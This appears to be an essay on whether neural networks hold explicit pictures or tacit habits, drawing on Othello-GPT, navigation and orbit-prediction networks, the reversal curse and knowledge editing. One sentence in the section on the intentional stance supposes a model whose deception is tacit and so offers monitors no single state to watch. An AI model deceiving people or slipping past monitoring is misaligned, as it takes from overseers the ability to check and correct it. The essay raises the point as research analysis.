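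Dennett argued that explicit information always depends on some tacit know-how, and Smith later applied his argument to features. A stored sentence does nothing by itself, so some mechanism has to read it and respond correctly. If that mechanism relies on stored instructions, another mechanism has to read those. In a finite machine, this has to end with parts that respond correctly without instructions. A pocket calculator, for instance, adds because of the layout of its circuits, not because it looks up the rules of addition. We have to investigate each system to find out how much of its competence is tacit.

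Dennett's best-known example is from his review of *The Language of Thought*, in which Jerry Fodor argued that thinking uses explicit inner sentences. The designer of a chess program had told Dennett that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early".

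Suppose a chess program scores positions partly by counting the moves available to its pieces. After each side has moved its king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares from its starting position but could move to 13 from h5. The program brings the queen out because this raises the count.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires an explicit state only where a thought acts as a cause, for example as a step in reasoning. In the chess program, the count causes the moves, and calling the program fond of early queen moves only describes the result. He also accepted that the rules a system follows can be built in, as long as the data it applies them to are explicit. So he and Dennett agreed that some know-how is tacit, and disagreed mostly about how much of thinking needs explicit data.

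### Why explicit data seem necessary

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is productive and systematic. It is productive because people can understand any number of sentences they have never encountered, and systematic because anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Someone who knows 100 names and 50 verbs can understand 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 sentences of this form. If understanding each sentence took a separate disposition, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody can understand one sentence of such a pair but not the other. If people instead have a reusable state for each word and a way of combining them, 150 states are enough, and the same states and way of combining them let a person understand both sentences.

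Yetman makes a related argument about behaviour that still succeeds when conditions change, using Shea's example of a squirrel that reliably gets to a bird feeder. If the squirrel has internal states for its goal and for the layout of the garden, one explanation covers all its routes, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each set of conditions. Yetman adds that a good explanation must do more than unify, since "what happens, happens" applies to every case without explaining any of them.

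Both arguments support explicit data better than they support explicit rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the induction head, a mechanism that lets a language model complete a repeated pattern. An attention head in an early layer marks each word with the word that came before it. When "Michael" occurs for the second time, a later head attends to the word marked as following "Michael", which is "Jordan", and raises its score. The mechanism works just as well on random strings, so it is entirely systematic. The marks are explicit, but the rule "repeat what came next last time" is in the weights and no state carries it.

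### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the network that learned to continue lists of Othello moves, provides a harder test of the distinction. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" doesn't directly show who owns which square.

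Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc had its own symbol, and nothing in the input showed that A4 is next to B4. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had just memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that started with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

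In Beckmann and Queloz's retelling, Li compares the network to a crow that listens through a window while two friends play a board game and call out their moves. The crow starts to call out legal moves. The friends then find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches their board. They rearrange the seeds, and when the crow comes back, it calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The grid is an explicit board by Dennett's definition, because it is a structure that something reads.

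To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. The 1.7% error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein report came from more flexible probes, which were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations step by step until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves in the altered position. The average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 without the edit. For positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

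The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained them to read whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. To see why, let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

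c = s · t.

The colour is the product of s and t, which no weighted sum of the two can equal, so a simple probe can't recover it even if both numbers are clear in the activations. Researchers started with the colours they could see, but the distinction between "mine" and "yours" suits a network that has to predict moves for both sides. How explicit the board is therefore depends partly on which description of it is used to read the activations. The description that matters is the one the network's own later layers use. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the network's moves as effectively as the more complicated edits had, with 0.10 errors on average.

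### How the network works out the board

A person following the game would update a board after every move. Othello-GPT has to work out the board in another way, because the finished board after move 20 exists only in its later layers, which the early layers processing move 21 can't access. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

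*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that OthelloGPT uses many local rules. One rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is often right, because the new disc may have captured its neighbours, but it also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is. In those cases the correct answer appears only in later layers, where other rules outweigh the mistake.

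The network also uses many local detectors to predict legal moves. A move can be made legal by 1,036 patterns of discs, and the report found single units in layers 4 to 6 that accurately detect about three-quarters of them. Some other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because players can reach the corners only later in a game. The network also gives higher scores to illegal squares next to a disc than to other illegal squares. This looks like the effect of a crude rule, since being next to a disc is necessary for a legal move but not sufficient.

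The evidence doesn't rule out that the network also has a more compact method. Switching off a pattern unit in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. A reader of the report also pointed out that the network has to check every square in a single run, so even a general rule would need a separate copy for each part of the board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched automatically for local rules, describing each unit by a short series of yes-or-no questions about the position. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, these questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation. When they replaced such units throughout the network with their descriptions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. They also switched off the units for a particular pattern. Outside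 the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. This shows that the units do roughly what their descriptions say, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so other parts of the network must support the move too. Singh and colleagues also mention work from 2025 on mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow rules of this kind.

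Sometimes the network seems to find legal moves before it has a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, perhaps because nearly every empty square is legal late in the game and a simpler test is enough. But editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed the moves it predicted, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without the edit. The network apparently uses both the board and another method to find legal moves.

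### Who can claim the board

The picture and habit accounts of the Othello network are each partly right. The positions of the discs are explicit, while the rules of the game seem to be tacit, which matches Fodor's distinction between data and rules. The 64 readable squares, and edits that work even in impossible positions, support the picture account. A defender of the habit account can reply that one set of local reactions produces the board and another reads it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says the network has a hidden internal model of both the rules and the board. This seems right only if a model can be partly tacit, because the evidence for the board comes from editing separate states, and the evidence for the rules comes from how the network moves between them.

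The explicit board is also less like a picture than it sounds. A picture shows which squares are neighbours, but the probes read each square separately, and an unordered list of 64 labels would pass the same test. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes learned and saw a shape a bit like the grid. Probes on an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid, so this is weak evidence of a picture-like layout. The network does treat A4, B4 and C4 as a line, but it seems to do so through rules specific to those squares, and it would have to learn the rules for another line separately.

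This network is probably not the only one that represents the board. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching internal states to the board without labelled examples, and very similar board features across the models.

### Addition by approximation

Language models seem to add numbers in a similarly piecemeal way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found units that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit that pattern. No single unit performs the addition, but together these units account for most of the model's correct answers.

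Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, and another determined that it ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. An estimate of 89 would have given 85 instead, so the method depends on a close enough estimate. Further mechanisms help make the answer reliable.

Researchers at Anthropic asked the model how it had reached the answer. Its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model has an explicit description of addition and a tacit way of adding that doesn't match it. People also often misdescribe how they do things, for example when they explain how they keep their balance on a bicycle.

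### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz organise findings like these into three tiers of understanding. At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a network connects different appearances of the same thing through a single direction, as Claude 3 Sonnet does with the Golden Gate Bridge. They locate the concept in the weights that dispose the network to activate this direction, and hold that the activation only makes the concept evident. They compare training with Dewey's view that ideas are tested by their consequences, because training keeps a direction only if it improves predictions.

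Their next tier is understanding the state of the world, which includes both fixed facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and changing ones, such as who owns the square E6. These differ in how explicit they are. In a simplified version of their account, the fact about the bridge is a large weight leading from the bridge direction to the San Francisco direction. Until the bridge comes up, the fact exists only as a tendency to go from one state to another, like a street in the taxi network. The weights stay the same from game to game, so they can't store who owns E6 in this way. Explicit states are therefore most useful for this kind of changing information.

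The highest tier is principled understanding, where one mechanism replaces many memorised cases. Their example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. So 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network places each number on a circle, turns by one number and then by the other, and scores each possible answer c by adding up

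cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different whole numbers k. The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. With k = 1, the correct answer 13 gets 1, but 14 gets 0.998, which is hard to tell apart. With k = 30, 14 gets only −0.10, but 62 gets 0.998. Since 62 gets −0.91 with k = 1, the two scores added together leave 13 as the clear winner.

Even here, no internal state represents the rule about remainders. A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so the network gets the right remainder without a separate step. The rule is tacit, but as general as an explicit one. During training, the network first memorised its examples and only later answered new questions correctly. This shift depended on a penalty for large weights, which pushed training away from the memorised answers.

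Beckmann and Queloz stress that larger models usually run several mechanisms in parallel and rarely work so neatly. Sometimes a general mechanism is present but cruder ones override it. For example, some models contain a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, yet they are less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations".

### The same picture from different networks

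Two systems can also behave identically even if only one is orderly inside. Kumar and colleagues argued for this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained other networks by the usual method to draw the same pictures.

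An evolved network and a trained network produced almost the same picture of a skull, but their internals were very different. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several separate places, and entangled, because it mixes up unrelated regularities.

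By Peirce's standard, the two networks have the same habits, since they respond alike to every point. But changing them would have different effects, and this difference seems important enough that a pragmatist should count it as part of a habit. A habit is supposed to be open to correction, and the skull's mouth is much easier to correct in a network where changing it doesn't also ruin the forehead.

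The claim that large language models are fractured in this way is still a hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues expect disorder to make networks worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things, and they suspect that training towards one narrow goal causes it. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the penalty on large weights produced an orderly solution for modular addition even though the goal was narrow. They also think people value simple principles partly because we can't keep a thousand separate rules in mind, a limit that networks don't have. But a thousand rules can leave gaps. Othello-GPT still occasionally makes an illegal move, which a short program containing the rules of the game would never do.

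### Representation as a useful description

Some philosophers think the search for explicit states takes talk of representation too seriously. Dennett calls their alternative the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably and no simpler description works as well, then on this view the system has those beliefs, whatever mechanism produces its behavior. The designer's remark about the rival chess program would therefore be true. An opponent who ignored it because the program contained no line about queens would have lost a useful way to predict the program's moves.

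Frances Egan's version separates two parts of an explanation. The theory proper describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes. What we ordinarily call content is a gloss on this theory that connects the computation to whatever we wanted to explain. Suppose somebody used Othello-GPT's 60 symbols for musical notes and composed by rules of the same form as Othello's. The mathematical description of the network would stay the same, but we would now say that its states track notes instead of discs. For Egan, nothing inside the network has to determine which description is correct, because the choice depends on our purposes. This makes many disputes about content much less worrying. For instance, we no longer need a single answer to whether a frog represents food or small dark moving things.

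A familiar objection to Dennett comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour would justify taking the intentional stance towards it, but it seems to understand nothing. A deflationist can reply that nobody could build such a machine. Even for Othello, ten legal moves at each of 60 turns would give 10⁶⁰ games, far more than any table could hold. Any real system that plays this well has to save space, and explicit states that represent the board are one way to do it. This reply is fair, but it gives the deflationist a reason to care about the mechanism.

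The difference between explicit and tacit remains even if content is only a gloss. Egan accepts that the vehicles are real, and whether a network has a separate vehicle for a particular content is a fact about the network. Researchers could change who the model represents as owning E6 by adding a direction to its activations. A programmer could not stop the chess program from moving its queen early with a similar edit, and would have to change how it counts moves, which would affect everything else it does. If a model's deception were like the chess program's queen moves, the intentional stance would still justify calling the model deceptive, but a safety team would have no single state to monitor.

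## Behavioural tests: what changes when one thing changes

Someone who only plays against the chess program can't tell whether it is following an explicit instruction to bring its queen out early or counting available moves, because both would lead to the same games. Changing the rules could show which it is doing. If queens could move only one square at a time, a program that counts moves would have little reason to bring its queen out early, while a program with the instruction would still do it.

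Two systems that give the same output for every input anyone has tried may still react differently to one new fact or one altered condition. Behavioural tests of representation make such a change and track how far its effects spread through a system's behaviour, which is evidence of how the system produces that behaviour. Researchers can run these tests without seeing a network's activations, which helps with models that companies keep private.

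### Five towns in a ring

Suppose five towns, A to E, lie in that order on a ring road. The table gives the next town on the shortest route for each of the 20 pairs of start and destination.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | B | B | E | E |
| B | A | – | C | C | A |
| C | B | B | – | D | D |
| D | E | C | C | – | E |
| E | A | A | D | D | – |

One traveller has memorised this table, and another works out each route from a map of the five roads. They give the same 20 answers when asked for the next step from one town to another.

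The road between A and B closes, which makes six entries wrong: A to B, A to C, B to A, B to E, C to A and E to B. The map reader deletes one road from the map and gets all six right. If the other traveller corrects only the entry for A to B, he sets out from A towards E. At E, his entry for B still sends him to A, so he goes back and forth between A and E forever.

Four of the six wrong entries lead onto the closed road. The other two, for C to A and E to B, lead along open roads into what is now a dead end, so an examiner who checks only whether the next step is possible would miss them.

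A habit can be more general than a table, however. A third traveller might always set out in the shorter direction, keep going until he arrives, and turn round if a road is blocked. He copes with the closure without a map, but on the way from C to A he walks to B first and needs five steps, while the map reader, who knows about the closure, needs three. An examiner who counts steps can still tell them apart.

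The map reader can also go wrong if her map lacks a road or she thinks she is at D when she is at C, and her mistakes may then look like those of someone with a bad table. Defenders of either account can therefore explain away a single unfavourable result. Their explanations are more convincing if they predict something else researchers can check.

### Detours in Manhattan

The best-known test of this kind is the detour test that Vafa and colleagues ran on the taxi networks. They forced either the legal move that the network ranked lowest or a random legal move, and varied how often they intervened. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

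| Training data | Replacement move | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Routes in the shortest-path training data average about 38 moves. If the test routes were about as long, 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of them would have contained no detour. Only 66% to 69% of the routes in the first column were valid, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a route invalid in most cases.

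This test closes no streets, so a complete table of next steps would work as well as a map. The shortest-path network seems to have had neither a complete table nor a map. It could continue from a corner only if it had arrived there by a sensible route. The habit account predicts this, because a shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so the network had never practised recovering from one.

The network seems to have only a partial picture. Beckmann and colleagues found that most intersections had no reliable pattern of their own inside it. A defender of the picture account could reply that the network has a map but uses it badly, which doesn't fit this finding. The network does track the compass direction of its destination, and when the researchers changed this internal signal, the taxi's course followed the new direction to within about 26 degrees.

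The random-walk network's success is harder to interpret. Random walks are full of detours, so its training included millions of examples of recovering from them. A general habit would therefore explain its results as well as a map would. Its failures are also ambiguous, as the dispute over a second test shows.

Vafa and colleagues based that test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that two situations count as different only if some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. The shortest such sequence may be long. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Checking only single moves would therefore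 make the program seem to keep track of the game, though it has no information about the board.

One test of the taxi networks used pairs of routes that end at the same corner with the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. On this measure, called compression, the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 and the shortest-path network scored 0.10. Another test used pairs of routes that end in different situations. The random-walk network found almost all the continuations that should be allowed after one route but not the other, while the shortest-path network found 20%.

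The compression test measured how hard the rest of the journey was, so the random-walk network's score of 0.50 does not show that it often failed to recognise when two routes had led to the same corner. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and the activations identified the correct shared corner every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The network still located the taxi correctly at the start of nearly every continuation, but it tended to lose its place on the way.

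Vafa and colleagues tested whether random errors could explain the impossible streets in the map they drew from the random-walk network's routes. They randomly changed moves in correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out scattered errors, but the network could still be losing track of its position, since its next move may then suit a different intersection. Beckmann and colleagues could produce illegal moves in journeys that had been going well by weakening the position signal and adding noise to it. Removing the noise from failing journeys cut the probability the network assigned to illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

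One of the smaller networks trained on random walks recovered from detours in 77.5% of journeys, against 63.1% for the large network, although its map was no better. It lost its place a third as often. The test therefore depends on both the quality of a network's map and how reliably the network uses it. A habit theorist can also count keeping one's place as a trained skill, so the detour results for the random-walk network don't favour either account, and the evidence that it has a map comes from interventions. The collapse of the shortest-path network is still good evidence that it lacks a usable map.

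Later work on language models has found the same weakness. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) took a model trained to navigate and tested it on 10,000 routes that it had already got right. After a forced turn onto a different road, the model's next step was a valid road only 11.85% of the time. The study concludes that the model's grasp of the road network isn't coherent, but adds that the model may have failed to identify its location. We can't tell which explanation is right without examining the activations.

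### From orbits to forces

A detour changes the situation and leaves the task the same. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task. They trained a transformer on the simulated movements of planets in 10 million solar systems and then tested whether it could easily learn to predict something else, the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

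F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

They chose the example of planetary orbits because of its history. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses, but his method didn't extend to other problems. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and much else. If the network predicts orbits from masses, distances and speeds, it already has the information it needs to work out forces and should learn to do so from a few examples. If it has only a habit of continuing orbits, learning to work out forces may be almost as hard for it as for a network that was never trained on orbits.

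The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then gave it the true force at 1% of the observed points in our own solar system and trained it a little further. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the forces it predicted. Five samples of its predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was

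F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they ran the same search on the predictions of a very simple method that was given the true masses and distances and copied from the two most similar known cases. This recovered Newton's law all five times.

One objection is that an orbit may not contain enough information to work out the force, because a light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path. In the tests with formulas, the researchers allowed for this by revealing the force at two points in every system, so that only the distance varied within each system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got another wrong formula.

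The network succeeds in unfamiliar solar systems, so its skill is fairly general. But that skill apparently doesn't depend on any quantities that the network can easily reuse to calculate forces. This favours the habit account, unless the network has a picture of something other than forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) supports that possibility. It traced part of the failure to the way the original network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the vectors for neighbouring intervals started out no more similar than any other two. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a few fuzzy clouds. Without a precise position for the planet, a network will have trouble computing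 its distance from the sun, and therefore the force.

Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. This improved the predictions but didn't produce Newton's account. When a network could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse better (R² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). When it could use only the current and previous positions, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

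Two positions are enough because of a standard approximation,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

where Δt is the time between observations. Suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1, and choose units in which the acceleration towards the sun is also 1. With Δt = 0.2, the planet's horizontal coordinate was 0.98007 and is now 1. The formula predicts

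2 × 1 − 0.98007 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.97993,

and the correct value is 0.98007. A network with so short a memory has a good reason to calculate the acceleration, while one with 100 positions can fit a curve through them. The longer memory also led to better predictions of distant positions, because noise in a single observation matters less to the fitted curve.

A defender of the picture account can say that the long-memory network has Kepler's picture of an orbit rather than Newton's, while a habit theorist can say that each network learned whichever quantities its training conditions made useful. The experiment doesn't show which is right, partly because it relied on probes. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would do much better in truly unfamiliar situations, but they didn't repeat the test in which networks learn to predict forces. They also gave every sun the same mass, which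 makes the pull on a planet easier to work out.

Failing to learn forces is therefore evidence against one particular world model. Vafa and colleagues accept that their method can only test models that a researcher has thought of, but it can also test the habit account, because that account predicts which situations a network should confuse. They trained networks on a walker who moves along a line of five positions by stepping left, stepping right or staying still. Stepping off either end is illegal, so the three middle positions allow the same moves. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, taught the network the labels for 100 sample walks, and recorded the labels it gave to new walks. They repeated this 100 times with different labels.

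On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the transformer scored 0.71 for positions with different legal moves and 0.63 for those with the same legal moves. Four other types of network showed the same tendency, as did networks trained on Othello. So the networks are more likely to confuse situations that call for the same response, as the habit account predicts. But the transformer's gap is modest, and the random-walk taxi network groups corners in the same way even though it has an accurate map. Grouping by response is evidence that habits shape a network's internal states, but it doesn't rule out a stored picture.

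Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 observations with ten forces filled in and had to supply the rest. Most of their answers were poor, although the models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise that the law applied.

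### Facts that work in one direction

Anyone who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can also say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If a language model stored the fact as a link between two people, it should be able to name either person when given the other. If it only had a habit of producing one name in response to the other, training it to name the mother might not help it name the son.

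Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with facts about invented people, which couldn't have been in the models' original training data. One such fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The researchers trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order, and then asked questions in both orders.

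| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

On the reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set, so it wasn't narrowly missing the answer. Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The celebrity result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training data contained, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

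The training procedure makes the failure unsurprising. Training on "A is B" reduces the error −ln p(B | A), where p(B | A) is the probability of B after A. Nothing in this expression directly rewards a higher probability of A after B. Yet the second probability often follows from the first. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, and a model gives a description a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.0001 after each of the other 999. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the right name given the description is

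0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.90.

A patient user could therefore find the film's director by asking the model about every name in turn. In that sense the model has the information, but it can't retrieve the name when given the film. Defenders of the picture account can reply that a one-way fact might be an explicit record with a bad index. A telephone directory explicitly lists names and numbers, but it is nearly useless for finding the owner of a number because it is sorted by name.

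If the reply is right, a better index would let the model use the same record in both directions. Researchers soon tested this and found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on one reversed task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that changing the training data is enough, even for models that only predict the next word.

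However, better answers in reverse don't show that the model has a single record, so Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside repaired models in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Their simplest test used 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented things. The training data contained 19,800 facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. Models trained just to predict the next item still scored close to 0% when asked for the 200 in reverse, despite seeing so many examples of the relations being reversible. A model trained to fill in gaps, using the text on both sides, scored 100%. On a set of invented celebrities, a model trained this way scored 86.4%, but the score was 0% when the training never left a gap where the first person's name belonged.

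So the model needed practice at producing the first name from the second, and practice in the opposite direction alone wasn't enough. The resulting habit was fairly general, since the model could also produce the name when the question was worded differently. Its internal states showed no sign of a shared record, and the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. In an ordinary language model trained with a version of the gap method, a linear probe couldn't distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts.

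This is like a traveller who corrects the entry for A to B and later has to correct the one for B to A. It counts against a single record with a bad index, but not decisively, because a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection and the comparison of distances used only 20 facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that some reversals require the inverse relation as well as swapped names. If femps are more dangerous than glons, then glons are less dangerous than femps, so a model that only swaps the names gets the answer wrong.

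Language models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 did this well. The prompt's text is present in the activations, where the attention mechanism can search it starting from either half of the fact, while a fact learned in training is spread over weights that the model can't search. The same model may therefore treat a fact rather like an entry on a map when it has just read it, and like a habit when it learned it in training. Small models are less reliable at reversing facts in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that models the size of GPT-2 were biased towards the wrong name when they had to complete the reverse of a context sentence naming a man's son.

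### Editing one fact

Closing a road in the ring changed six answers. Changing a fact in a language model should also change other answers, and researchers call these changes ripple effects. They study them with knowledge editing, a group of methods for making a model give a new answer to one question without retraining it from scratch. Many of these methods change a small part of the weights. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of tests called RippleEdits.

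*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of the tests with the musician Prince. Suppose an edit gives him a new sibling.

- If someone asks for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should now give the new sibling's profession.
- Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so a question about the sibling of its founder should also get the new answer.
- The same goes for a question about Prince Roger Nelson, his full name.
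- The name of Prince's mother should stay the same.

Another test checks what follows logically from the edit. After an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, for instance, the model should also list Prince as that person's sibling.

A map reader would get all of these right after one change. A model with a separate habit for each question would change only its answer to the edited question and perhaps to close paraphrases. The original study found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce the expected consequences. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and that further steps lower their accuracy even more. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), the logical consequences are the hardest.

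In 2026, editing one fact in a model still made others wrong. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested typical editing methods. On average, 62.53% of the related facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.74% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong.

The edits spread widely but in the wrong places, which neither account predicts in its simple form. In a table, an edit would leave the other entries alone, and in a map, it would change only the right ones. Related facts may share weights, as one would expect if a habit extends to whatever the network treats as similar, or the editing methods may be crude. A crude edit could damage other facts even if the network had an accurate map and used it correctly, just as tearing a road out of a paper map may also remove half of the next town.

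Poor ripple effects are therefore better evidence about editing methods than about how a model stores what it knows. Changes to activations can be much cleaner, as the swap from "France" to "China" in a Claude model showed. To test whether the problem lies in the editing method or in how the model stores facts, researchers could teach a model the new fact through ordinary training and ask the same related questions. If the answers still changed in the wrong places, the editing method could not be the cause.

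The more informative result is that in the original study, simply putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the established editing methods. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model must already be able to work out many of the consequences. A traveller who had only memorised a table could not work out what follows from the road being closed.

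## Networks that learn by acting and from correction

The taxi networks learned from records of finished trips. In reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Dewey had in mind, the network chooses an action, the action changes its situation, and training makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. Because training rewards only successful action, one might expect it to produce habits and no pictures.

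### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents (programs that choose actions) to move through simulated copies of real houses. Each agent controlled a cylinder 20 centimetres wide that could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees, or stop to signal that it had arrived. The agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position but couldn't see or feel anything, so it could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and travelling less than 25 centimetres. It was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Neither the network's design nor its training included a map.

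In houses that were new to them, the agents reached 95.1% of their goals. Their efficiency, a score that compares each path with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. The researchers also wrote a program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Its efficiency was only 46%, although they gave it the better direction along the wall. The agents also spent most of their time near walls, which looks like a sensible habit for an agent that can't see.

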